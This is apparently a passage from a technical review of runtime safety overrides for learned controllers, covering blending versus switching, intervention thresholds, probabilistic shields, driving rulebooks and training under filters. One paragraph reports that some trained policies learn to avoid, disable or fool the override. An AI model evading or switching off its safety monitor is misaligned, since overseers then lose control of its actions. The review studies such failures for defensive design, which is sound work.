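or zero if the numerator is negative. For the car, the margin can be the amount by which the acceleration falls below 0.0256. Suppose the policy's proposals average +0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of an unsafe step, so β is 2.33. The weight must then be 0.50, compared with 0.43 without noise.

Cao and colleagues consider σ too unreliable to estimate during learning. They use this formula only to justify the general shape of λ, so the 1% limit does not carry over to the running system. For protection at the boundary, AutoSafe uses a hard takeover. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, λ becomes 1 and the system applies only the backup's action.

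### AutoSafe against hard switching

Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground to deliver a package. They compared AutoSafe with a Simplex-style switch that used the same backup and monitor, and with AdaLam, an earlier blending method that adjusts its weight only to improve task performance. The table gives the average return over five random seeds, with the average number of safety violations in brackets.

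| Task | No override | Hard switching | AdaLam | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478.6 (74.4) | 384.5 (0) | 473.7 (39.8) | 477.7 (0) |
| Glucose | −155.0 (24.4) | −124.0 (0) | −384.1 (0) | −131.2 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 (2,437) | 17.5 (50) | 88.8 (47,150) | 740.8 (0) |
| Quadruped | 601.5 (1,896) | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 477.4 (961) | 2,015.2 (0) |

AutoSafe had no violations in any of these runs. AdaLam also blends the two actions, but its weight has no required value at the boundary. It had tens of thousands of violations on the quadrotor, so blending alone does not explain why AutoSafe was safe.

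Hard switching did slightly better on the glucose task. That difference may not mean much, because the backup alone scored −129.7 in the switching program and −141.5 in the AutoSafe program, although it should have behaved identically in both. Neither method gained much from learning on this task.

The result is far clearer for the quadrotor, where hard switching scored 17.5, not much more than the 11.2 that the backup scored alone. Timing data from one seed suggest that the backup was in control most of the time. Choosing an action took 0.31 ms on average with switching and 2.70 ms with the unguarded policy, and the backup is faster because it needs only a matrix multiplication. Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to abrupt interventions that destabilised training. A hard override also cuts off part of the policy's learning signal.

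On the quadruped, AutoSafe's lead of 135 points is small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 758 for AutoSafe and 462 for switching. The ranking also depends on the threshold at which the backup takes full control. For the cart-pole and glucose tasks, the main comparison set this threshold at 0, the edge of the recoverable region. It used 0.5, which is further inside the region, for the two robots.

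| Threshold | Quadrotor, AutoSafe | Quadrotor, switching | Quadruped, AutoSafe | Quadruped, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498.0 (1.0) | 142.9 (53.6) | 3,484.7 (1.0) | 1,558.6 (1.4) |
| 0.25 | 564.0 (0.2) | 13.9 (30.4) | 2,549.6 (0.6) | 2,072.8 (0.6) |
| 0.5 | 740.8 (0) | 17.5 (50.0) | 2,015.2 (0) | 1,880.5 (0.2) |
| 0.75 | 693.8 (0) | 22.7 (0) | 1,479.2 (0) | 1,969.6 (0) |
| 1 (backup only) | 9.9 (0) | 11.2 (0) | 1,416.6 (0) | 1,416.6 (0) |

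AutoSafe performed best on the quadrotor at every threshold that left the policy any control. On the quadruped, it performed far better than the alternatives at a threshold of 0, but hard switching performed best at 0.75.

A minimal-correction filter in the same comparison did badly, with 17,502 violations on the quadruped. Its barrier functions came directly from the task's limits, such as those on position and height. The same shortcut left the example car with no permitted action. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped, so this result is weak evidence against well-designed filters.

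### When the backup has a different goal

The backup in the cart-pole task steers the cart towards the centre of the track. To create a conflict, Cao and colleagues gave the policy a target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the centre. With AutoSafe, the policy learned well at all three distances and relied less on the backup over time. With hard switching, interventions declined at first, but at 0.1 and 0.2 m the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps. The error of the network that estimates future reward rose sharply at the same point, and learning stalled.

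The learned sharpness increased with the distance between the two goals, so AutoSafe gave less weight to a backup that was pulling the cart the wrong way. Fixed schedules for raising *p* worked about as well as learning it on every task except the quadrotor.

The hardware trial used a real cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, ran the controller 50 times a second while a remote workstation trained the policy and sent updates to the Pi. Over three runs, the policy improved without unsafe behaviour and λ fell. The trial shows that the method can run on modest hardware, but cart-pole is one of the tasks where hard switching also prevented every violation in simulation.

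AutoSafe needs a model of the machine good enough to design the backup and the monitor. Cao and colleagues warn that an inaccurate or overly cautious model can still limit what the policy learns. In further simulations, where they adapted the safe region during operation, AutoSafe kept a cart-pole between two moving obstacles and steered a quadrotor around a fixed one.

### Learning only the weight

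Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, trained only the arbitration rule. Their simulated racing car has two fixed, hand-designed controllers. One follows a planned racing line, and the other steers towards free space detected by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Thirty times a second, a small network sets the weight for blending their steering and speed commands. Its training rewarded progress and overtaking, and penalised collisions, small clearances and rapid changes in the weight.

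The obstacle avoider has not been verified as a backup, so giving it full weight does not guarantee safety. A separate monitor above both controllers therefore stops the car if the clearance ahead is too small or the sensor data are too old. Outside overtaking situations, the system sets the avoider's weight to zero and the car follows its line.

The network trained on one track and then had to overtake a slower car on another. With normal sensing, it succeeded in all 10 runs. A planner that simulates a few steering options and picks the best succeeded in 9 and ran out of time in the other. The planner was faster on average, at 24 ms per decision against the network's 32 ms, but its slowest decision took 62 ms against the network's 47 ms. Both of these slowest decisions took longer than the 33 ms between control steps.

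Elgouhary and El-Wakeel then added 5 cm of random error to the lidar distances, delayed the scans by 200 ms and replaced 30% of them with the previous scan. They also inserted false obstacles 10 cm from the sensor in 0%, 20% or 40% of scans, and did 30 runs per setting. The blended controller's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the planner's as false obstacles became more common. The planner mostly failed by running out of time or getting too close to the other car.

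Elgouhary and El-Wakeel suggest that the network coped better because it uses summaries of the scan, such as the clearance ahead, instead of checking every possible path against individual readings. They did not test the smoothing, the overtaking mode or the stop monitor separately. They also did not compare blending with a hard switch between the same two controllers, so the study doesn't show how much the blending contributed. The evidence comes from one overtaking situation in simulation.

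### Certifying a blend

Jäger and colleagues preferred switching for their delivery robot partly because they consider blended control hard to certify. While λ is between 0 and 1, the machine follows neither controller, so a proof about the backup alone does not describe the machine's motion. Under blending, the machine can come to rest in places where neither controller would stop it, or the two commands can cancel each other. Proving that λ is right in every state may also force designers to bring in the backup earlier than necessary.

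A hard trigger at the boundary removes much of the difficulty of proving safety. If λ is always 1 by the time the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region, the proof depends only on the backup's behaviour there, and λ can vary in any smooth way inside the region. The certifier then has to check much the same things as in the Simplex architecture.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of blending on this principle in a modified F-16, covering 14 scenarios over five flights. The override enforced limits on acceleration forces, altitude and position, and every limit held even when the pilot deliberately tried to break it. Although the main controller was the pilot, the override would treat a learned policy's commands the same way. The tests show that the method can work in flight, but 14 scenarios are far too few to establish that it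 fails as rarely as commercial aviation requires.

The trigger does nothing for progress. A car that hovers 35 cm from the wall is safe and will never set it off.

The result also depends on what the trigger tests. In the car example, a trigger that tests the proposed action would reject +1 and apply full braking, so the blend would become a hard switch. With η at 5 or 10, a trigger that tests only the present state would act one step too late. The trigger would have to test the state that the blended action leads to. At η = 3, this test would allow the first step and block the second.

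Even with a hard takeover, the threshold has to be set correctly. AutoSafe's hard takeover was active at every threshold, but the two simulated robots still averaged one violation each when the threshold was 0. Raising it to 0.5 eliminated the violations but reduced the quadruped's return by 42%.

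## Weighing costs and ranking rules

The rules so far sort actions into safe and unsafe. That works for the car and the wall, where distance, speed and brakes determine whether the car will crash. With gusts of wind, slippery patches or pedestrians, almost every action carries some chance of harm, including the backup controller's. The designer then has to decide how much task performance to give up for a given reduction in risk. One way is to score harm and task performance on the same scale and compare the actions' expected scores. The other is to rank safety above the task, so that task performance is used only to choose between equally safe actions.

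### The threshold for intervening

Suppose an intervention costs *c*, in lost time or a failed task, and harm costs *H*. Let *p* be the probability of harm if the policy's action goes ahead, and *q* the probability that an intervention averts harm that was coming. Letting the action through costs *pH* on average. Intervening costs *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*, because some of the harm happens anyway. The override should therefore intervene when

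*p* > *c*/(*qH*).

With *c* = 1, *H* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.8, the threshold is 1 in 800. If the probability of harm is 1%, the average loss is 10 from letting the action through and 3 from intervening. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the average losses are 0.1 and 1.02, so the policy should keep control.

The formula fits the two alarms compared earlier. For the elevator door, *c* is tiny, so a slight suspicion is enough, while for the fighter's pull-up *c* is very large.

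Designers rarely know *H* or *p* precisely. The table shows what happens if one of them is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Error | The override intervenes when the true probability exceeds | Largest extra expected cost of one decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 800 | 0 |
| *H* or *p* ten times too high | 1 in 8,000 | 0.9 |
| *H* or *p* ten times too low | 1 in 80 | 9 |

An error in *H* moves the threshold as far as the same error in *p* does. In a single decision, underestimating the danger can do ten times as much harm as overestimating it. But a machine that is nearly always safe makes far more low-risk decisions than high-risk ones, so the small harms from needless interventions can add up to more than the harm from underestimating danger.

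The formula also treats each decision as the last chance to intervene. If an intervention would work just as well a tenth of a second later, the override should wait, because the danger may pass. The best time to intervene depends on how the situation is likely to develop.

### Learning when to open the parachute

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) had an override learn this timing by trial and error. It guarded a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the flight. The override received a penalty of 1 (*H* in the notation above) for leaving the airspace and a penalty that the designers could vary (*c*) for opening the parachute. Nothing else was penalized. Raising *c* makes the override open the parachute less often.

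The simulator tracked more than 250 variables, but the override used only the distances to the edge of the airspace, the drone's speed, the wind and whether the parachute was open. It estimated the value of continuing and the value of opening the parachute, each as a weighted sum of these quantities, because engineers can inspect and verify such sums more easily than a neural network.

Learning by random trial was difficult because opening the parachute ends the flight. If 1% of steps were random and half of those opened the parachute, fewer than 1% of 1,000-step flights would finish without it. In the first attempts, the parachute opened on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the learning from flights recorded under a simple rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

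Without any override, random winds pushed the drone out of its airspace on about a quarter of flights. Lazarus and colleagues varied the learned override's penalty for opening the parachute and the distance at which the simple rule opened it. The learned override consistently achieved a better balance between keeping the drone inside its airspace and rarely opening the parachute. The test covered only one short mission, and the simple rule ignored speed and wind, so some of the learned override's advantage may come from the extra information rather than from learning.

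### Using the policy as much as safety allows

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, maximised use of the untrusted controller, with safety as a fixed requirement. They proved that a large enough penalty for harm gives the same result as banning it.

The proof compares the penalty with everything the system could gain. Let *r* be the largest reward for one step, and let a reward *t* steps ahead count γ*ᵗ* times its face value, with γ below 1. All rewards together are then worth at most *r*/(1 − γ). In a system with *n* states and no randomness, a switching rule that looks only at the current state and ever reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than *n* steps. A penalty of

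*r* / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

therefore outweighs any possible gain. If the best rule under this penalty has a total of zero or more, it is safe, and no safe rule earns more.

With γ = 0.995, the value used in training, and 10,000 states, the required penalty would be about 10²⁴ times the reward for a step. Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states with the maximum length of a run, at most 400 steps, which reduces the penalty to about 1,500 times that reward. If the machine's motion is partly random, the designer also has to divide by the probability of the least likely path of that length, which raises the penalty again.

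Their method can also allow actions that a Simplex override would block. Suppose the backup cannot recover from a certain state, but the untrusted controller always steers straight back out of it. The Simplex architecture keeps the system away from that state, while a switch that has learned how the untrusted controller behaves can let the system pass through. But the safety of this switch depends on that particular policy, so engineers can no longer retrain the policy without repeating the safety work.

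Miller and colleagues tested the learned switch on simulated vehicles that follow a leader and compared it with a switch that calculates every state the untrusted controller could reach in the near future. The table shows the share of time the untrusted controller was in charge, averaged over 100 random runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachable-state switch |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another in a straight line | 65.3% | 19.5% |
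| Vehicle following a circling leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among ground obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers in formation, with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

No run broke a safety rule under either switch. In separate tests with altered starting positions, the reachable-state switch failed in one of three straight-line cases, a third switch based on ordinary simulation failed in two, and the learned switch never failed. But with the circling leader and no obstacle, the simulation-based switch also stayed safe, and it used the untrusted controller 65–69% of the time, compared with 48–53% for the learned switch.

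With four followers, the learned switch took about 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 876 for the reachable-state calculation. However, the evidence for its safety comes only from these tests, because the theorem covers the exact best rule and a trained network only approximates it.

The amount of time the learned policy spends in control is also a doubtful measure of success. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the following car for staying in its assigned zone instead of for using the untrusted controller, the switch used that controller only 5.6% of the time. A designer who rewards use of the policy may increase its use without improving the result.

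### Blocking an action for its relative risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid putting a price on harm by comparing each action with the safest one available. For every action *a* in state *s*, they compute val(*a*), the probability of harm if the system takes *a* and then makes the safest possible choices. Let opt(*s*) be the lowest of these values. The shield allows an action only if

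δ · val(*a*) ≤ opt(*s*),

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

Suppose braking carries a 1% risk, coasting 3% and accelerating 10%. With δ = 0.25, the shield allows up to four times the lowest risk, so it permits coasting and blocks accelerating. A larger δ is stricter. The definition uses a ratio, although the paper's introduction describes δ as a limit on how much an action may increase the risk, which sounds like a difference.

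The ratio always leaves at least one action available. A fixed cap of, say, 0.5% would leave the car in this example with none. But the ratio also makes the shield strictest where there is least danger. If one action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action with even a tiny risk. If the safest action has a 30% risk, a shield with δ = 0.25 blocks nothing, because an action's risk would have to exceed 30% / 0.25 = 120% to be blocked.

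Jansen and colleagues tested the shield, which calculated risks ten steps ahead, in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the player never won, because ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded. If the player stopped making progress, the researchers lowered δ until the player moved on. The task therefore influenced how much risk the shield allowed, even though the method set no explicit trade-off between risk and progress.

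*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) also uses the name "probabilistic shield", but for a different design that works with degrees of safety instead of rejecting actions outright.

### A limit on total risk

A rule that judges one step at a time does not limit the risk of a whole trip. Suppose each of the policy's actions has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing harm. This is below the threshold of 1 in 800, so the override never intervenes, but after 1,000 steps the chance that harm has occurred is 63%. The threshold is still correct in terms of expected cost, because 1,000 interventions would cost more than the harm they averted. However, it does not keep the share of trips that end in harm below one in a hundred, as a regulator might require.

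Jansen and colleagues' shield has the same gap because it assumes that the safest choices will follow the present action, when the policy may take another risk at the next step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can close this gap without sometimes interfering with a policy that was within the limit.

Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to the left or right junction. At each junction, one action is safe and the other always causes harm, and the probability of harm must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action at only one junction meets this limit, but a policy that takes it at both causes harm every time. The shield's only input is the junction the robot has reached. If the shield allows the harmful action at both junctions, it fails to enforce the limit, but if it blocks the action at either one, it interferes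 with a policy that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues show that such a case exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because the shield can then check each action on its own. Where absolute safety is possible, it is therefore easier to enforce than a limit that allows a small risk.

One compromise is a risk budget. At each step, the shield takes the extra risk of the policy's choice compared with the safest one, multiplies it by the probability of having reached that point, and adds it to a running total. It allows the choice while

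total extra risk ≤ permitted risk − lowest risk possible from the start.

This "optimistic" shield never blocks a policy that meets the limit, but it assumes the safest behaviour on every path the robot didn't take. The harmful action at either junction would use exactly the 50% budget, so the shield would allow it at both. A "pessimistic" version assumes the worst behaviour on the other paths. It enforces the limit, but in tests it allowed no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

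Heck and colleagues' better solution is to decide in advance which risks to permit, such as taking the harmful action only at the left junction. Their method goes through recorded decisions one by one, adds each as a permission, and keeps it only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignores safety and, without a shield, crashes on 24% of trips. The middle column shows a shield that limits the increase in risk at each step. Each cell gives the probability of a crash and the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed.

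| Permitted risk | Safest actions only | Limit on each step | Permissions from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%; 21% allowed | 0.1%; 21% allowed | 1.0%; 22% allowed |
| 5% | 0%; 21% allowed | 0.1%; 21% allowed | 5.0%; 26% allowed |
| 20% | 0%; 21% allowed | 24.0%; all allowed | 20.0%; 66% allowed |

The step-by-step limit blocked almost everything or nothing. Permissions based on records always stayed within the total limit, but the policy used the whole allowance and gained little freedom at 1% and 5%. A permitted risk can easily become the actual risk when the task rewards taking it. The method also needs a complete model of the probabilities, which few real machines have.

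### Ranking, with and without a tolerance

A lexicographic order ranks actions by the first objective and uses the second only to choose among the actions that do best on the first, much as a dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters match. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that even an infinitesimal gain on the first objective therefore outweighs a large gain on the second. The requirements of the F-16's ground-collision system follow this kind of order.

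*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example of how much can be lost this way. The violation score estimates how badly each action would break the rules.

| Action | Expected violation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 |
| C | 0.2 | 15 |

A comes first under strict ranking, although C brings 50% more reward with only a small expected violation. Adding a tolerance fixes this by treating small differences on the first objective as ties. With a tolerance of 0.5, A and C tie on that objective, and C comes first because its reward is higher. With a tolerance of 1 or more, B comes first.

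The tolerance has to apply to each action's gap from the safest action, because comparing actions in pairs can produce a cycle with no best action. For example, with a tolerance of 0.9, B and C may be close enough in violations to count as tied, so B wins on reward. C beats A in the same way. But A and B differ by more than 0.9, so A beats B on safety. If the gap is measured from A, the safest action, only A and C are within the tolerance, and C wins on reward.

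*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) applies ranking to a different problem. It argues for ranking because people often agree which objective matters more but can't justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33. It acknowledges that someone still has to choose a number for the tolerance. A tolerance at each step can also add up. If the policy uses its full allowance of a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm at every step, the chance of harm over 1,000 steps is nearly 10%.

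### When the two methods disagree

With the earlier values of *c* = 1, *H* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.8, if a proposed action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm, an intervention would reduce that chance to 1 in 50,000.

Under weighing, the action goes ahead because its expected cost is 0.1, compared with 1.02 for intervening. Under strict ranking, the override intervenes because that carries the lower risk of harm, 1 in 50,000, and the task doesn't count. If the same situation arises 10,000 times, weighing leads to one harm on average, at a total cost of 1,000. Ranking leads to an average of 0.2 harms, but its total cost is 10,200 because it includes the cost of the interventions. Someone who prefers ranking here must either think that harm costs far more than 1,000 or reject the comparison.

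*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) gives an example where the choice changes the whole route. A simulated robot moves on a grid and slips sideways on 20% of its moves. It has to reach the right-hand side, and a safety rule forbids it from spending two steps in a row in one marked cell. The route through that cell always gets the robot across but breaks the rule 20% of the time. The other route never breaks the rule but leaves the robot permanently stuck 36% of the time.

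Bozkurt and colleagues ranked safety first, the task second and efficiency third, and the robot learned to take the safe route, which completes the task 64% of the time. A robot trained only to maximise the chance of satisfying both the task and the safety rule would take the risky route, which satisfies both 80% of the time. Under that single objective, a safety violation is no worse than getting stuck.

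Weighing can favor either route, depending on the penalty for a violation. If completing the task is worth 1 and a violation carries a penalty of *H*, the risky route is worth 1 − 0.2*H* and the safe one 0.64, so the safe route is worth more once *H* exceeds 1.8. The example is a good argument against lumping safety and the task together, but a designer who set the penalty at even twice the value of the task would choose the same route as the ranking.

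### Rulebooks for driving

A car has many more than two or three objectives, and some have no obvious order. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for its cars. Each rule scores every possible trajectory by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess, and a rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that has to break a rule can then break it as little as possible. Since no trajectory is ruled out completely, the car has a best choice even when every option is bad.

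A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority that may be incomplete. Two rules can have equal rank, or the designer can leave them uncompared. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if

for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y*, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* breaks less than *y*.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) still uses this definition. Suppose a car can either hit an obstacle in its lane or cross a double line to avoid it. Crossing breaks the line rule more, but it breaks the higher-ranked collision rule less, so crossing is better.

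If every rule has its own rank, the rulebook gives a lexicographic order. Designers can also give several rules the same rank and merge them into a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes ordinary weighing as the case where all rules have equal rank. A rulebook can therefore rank human safety above comfort and still weigh two comfort rules against each other.

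In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, changing how the rules were ranked changed what the car did. They gave their planner false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop and could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder.

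No difference in impact speed, however large, would have changed the second choice. The ranking worked as its designers intended, but in this case it put liability above the severity of the crash. Weighing the costs would have required the designers to state how much harder an impact they would accept to avoid blame.

The order of the rules also has to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests built on rulebooks, cites an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above road rules and drive against traffic. *ScenicRules* adjusts a default order by swapping groups of rules until the order best matches people's judgements of sample trajectories.

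In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) write the exceptions into the rules instead. Their care robot supervises a patient's exercises. When the patient stops, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already encouraged the patient, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the last one listed takes priority. Such rules are easy to read and change, but someone has to think of every exception beforehand.

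Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

### Whether catastrophe should have a price

One argument for ranking is that no amount of saved time can make up for a death, so a designer should not set an exchange rate between them. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adds a practical objection to weights, which is that designers have to set extreme values by hand and still get no guarantee that training will respect the priorities. *LexiSafe* (2026) tested a range of weights on crashes and found that raising the weight did not reliably reduce violations. No weight matched the safety of training on the objectives in order of priority. These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues' theorem that a large enough penalty makes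 the best policy safe, because that policy may still be hard to find.

Treating catastrophe as an infinite loss doesn't express the view properly, because every action with any chance of catastrophe would then have an infinite expected loss, and a risk of 1 in a billion would look as bad as 1 in 2. Ranking avoids this by comparing the probabilities directly. It also needs less information, because it only requires knowing which action is riskier. A monitor that overestimates every risk by a factor of ten would still rank the actions correctly, but the same error would move the expected-loss threshold from 1 in 800 to 1 in 8,000.

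The main objection to strict ranking is that zero risk is rarely attainable. Jansen et al. and Heck et al. both permit some risk for this reason. Strict ranking always picks the action with the lowest probability of harm, and exact ties are so rare that the task almost never affects the choice. A delivery drone that is safest on the ground would never take off. Small estimation errors can also determine the choice, because a difference between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 11 million may be only noise.

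Adding a tolerance to a ranking rule brings back a trade-off between safety and the task. The result is sometimes worse than explicit weighing, because a fixed tolerance permits the same risk for a trivial benefit as for a vital one. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 1,000 and an action with that much extra risk would save one second, worth 0.01. The ranking rule allows the action because it treats the risks as equal and counts the time saved as a gain. With *H* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.8, weighing would block the action if its extra risk exceeded 1 in 80,000.

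The objection rules out strict ranking as a complete rule for machines that face unavoidable risk, but it doesn't show that all objectives should be weighed on a single scale. Ranking is most convincing between objectives as different as human safety and passenger comfort, with a limit on the total risk of a trip rather than on the risk of each step. Within each rank, weighing is hard to avoid. Censi and colleagues argue that the priorities for safety and liability should be set by national and global regulation after public debate, not by engineers. Their argument also applies to the value of *H* and the permitted risk, which are harder for the public to see because they are numbers inside a program.

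## Training a policy that will be overruled

Engineers must decide whether to switch the override on while they train the policy. On a real machine they often have to, because learning by trial and error without protection could wreck it. In simulation they can train with or without the override. Their decision affects how good the policy can become and whether it is safe to run without the override later.

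### Proposals that lead to the same action

When the car is 2 m from the wall and moving at 1.9 m/s, a minimal-correction filter allows an acceleration of at most +0.0256. Proposals of +0.1, +0.5 and +1 therefore all produce the same motion and reward, so the learner can never tell from experience which is better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

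Aliasing matters because many learning algorithms improve a policy by following a slope. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value *q*(*s*, *u*) of taking action *u* in state *s*. They then adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction

∇θ π(*s*) · ∇ᵤ *q*(*s*, *u*).

The true value is flat beyond +0.0256, so the slope ∇ᵤ *q* is zero there. A policy that proposes +1 therefore gets no signal to lower its proposal, even if gentle braking would be best.

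With several controls, a filter hides only part of the slope. Suppose a flat boundary separates safe actions from unsafe ones, and the unit vector *n* points to the unsafe side. The filter moves an unsafe proposal straight back along *n*. A small change in the proposal then changes the executed action by that change multiplied by

*I* − *nn*ᵀ,

a matrix that deletes the part along *n* and keeps the rest. A filter that limits only acceleration still lets the policy learn about steering. A hard switch deletes everything, because it executes the backup's action whatever the policy proposed. This may be one reason why learning stalled under hard switching in the AutoSafe experiments.

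Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learner sees only its effects, or as the last layer of the policy, so that the learner computes gradients through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable values are the same either way under mild assumptions. Learning still differs, because a critic that treats the filter as part of the environment has to learn the flat region from data, and its approximation usually keeps some slope. When the filter is part of the policy, the matrix above enters the gradient calculation exactly and removes the signal. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

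### Recording, penalising and differentiating

One remedy is to store the executed action in the training data instead of the proposed one, so that the critic learns the results of the commands the motors actually received. The effect depends on the algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows which policies common algorithms converge to when their actions are altered before being executed.

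Q-learning values each executed action as if the best available action will follow, so it converges to the policy that would be best without an override. That policy has no incentive to disable or deceive the override, but it doesn't learn to work with it either. Convergence also requires the learner to keep trying every action. If the override always blocks an action, the learner can't try it, and the critic's value for that action remains an uncorrected guess.

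Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, adapt to the override. The resulting policies may brake early to avoid a takeover that would lower their reward. They may also enter states where the override is inactive, or switch it off. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, ignores the override if its updates use the next action the policy proposes, but adapts to it if they use the next action executed.

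A second remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the override intervenes. If φ(*s*, *u*) is the executed action, a penalty of *w*‖*u* − φ(*s*, *u*)‖² restores a slope to the flat region of the reward. For the car, the penalty is 0.95*w* for proposing +1 and 0.23*w* for proposing +0.5, which shows that the smaller proposal is nearer to a safe one. A fixed penalty per intervention would be the same for both. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier studies often found that proportional penalties worked better than fixed ones or none, and later tests on real quadrotors gave the same result.

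The penalty doesn't, in principle, lower the best achievable performance, because the policy can avoid it by proposing the action that would be executed anyway. But a policy that explores with random noise keeps crossing the boundary and being penalized, so it may learn to stay further from the boundary than it needs to.

Making the override a differentiable last layer of the policy takes extra computation at every training step and still loses the direction *n*. It needs an additional training term that pulls proposals towards safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with such a term, this arrangement matched or outperformed a penalised learner with the filter in its environment across a range of tasks. Neither arrangement gives the learner information about what a blocked action would have done. Retraining in the Neural Simplex architecture obtained that information by simulation.

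### What a perfect filter costs

All this concerns how easily a policy learns, but an override could also limit the best result that learning can reach. *The Safety Filter* had argued that an ideal override need not do so, and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved this for reinforcement learning in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

They call a filter φ perfect if, in every state of the safe set,

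- φ(*s*, *a*) is a safe action for every proposal *a*, and
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already safe.

An action counts as safe only if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so it covers both switching and minimal correction. The car's full-braking backup qualifies if the monitor checks each proposed action exactly, because that backup can recover from anywhere in the safe set.

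Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest expected total reward that any policy could earn from state *s* without ever risking a violation, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Let *V*φ\*(*s*) be the highest total that any policy, safe or not, could earn with the filter on. The theorem is that

*V*φ\*(*s*) = *V*\*(*s*) for every *s* in the safe set.

It also covers nearly optimal policies. If a policy comes within ε of the best filtered total, its filtered actions are safe and their total is within ε of the best safe total.

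The proof compares two equations. With the filter on, the best total satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E *V*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the reward for one step and *s*′ is the state that follows the executed action. For the best safe policy, the equation is

*V*(*s*) = max over safe *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(*s*′)].

A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and outputs every safe action the policy proposes. The possible outputs are therefore exactly the safe actions, so the maxima in the two equations are equal. For the car, both maxima are taken over accelerations from −1 to +0.0256. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two solutions are the same. By definition, a policy's total reward with the filter on is what its executed actions earn in the real environment, so the margin ε also applies there.

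The assumptions are that

- every training run starts in the safe set,
- the machine's behaviour and the rewards don't change over time, and rewards are bounded,
- a perfect filter exists, stays fixed, and is on both in training and in use.

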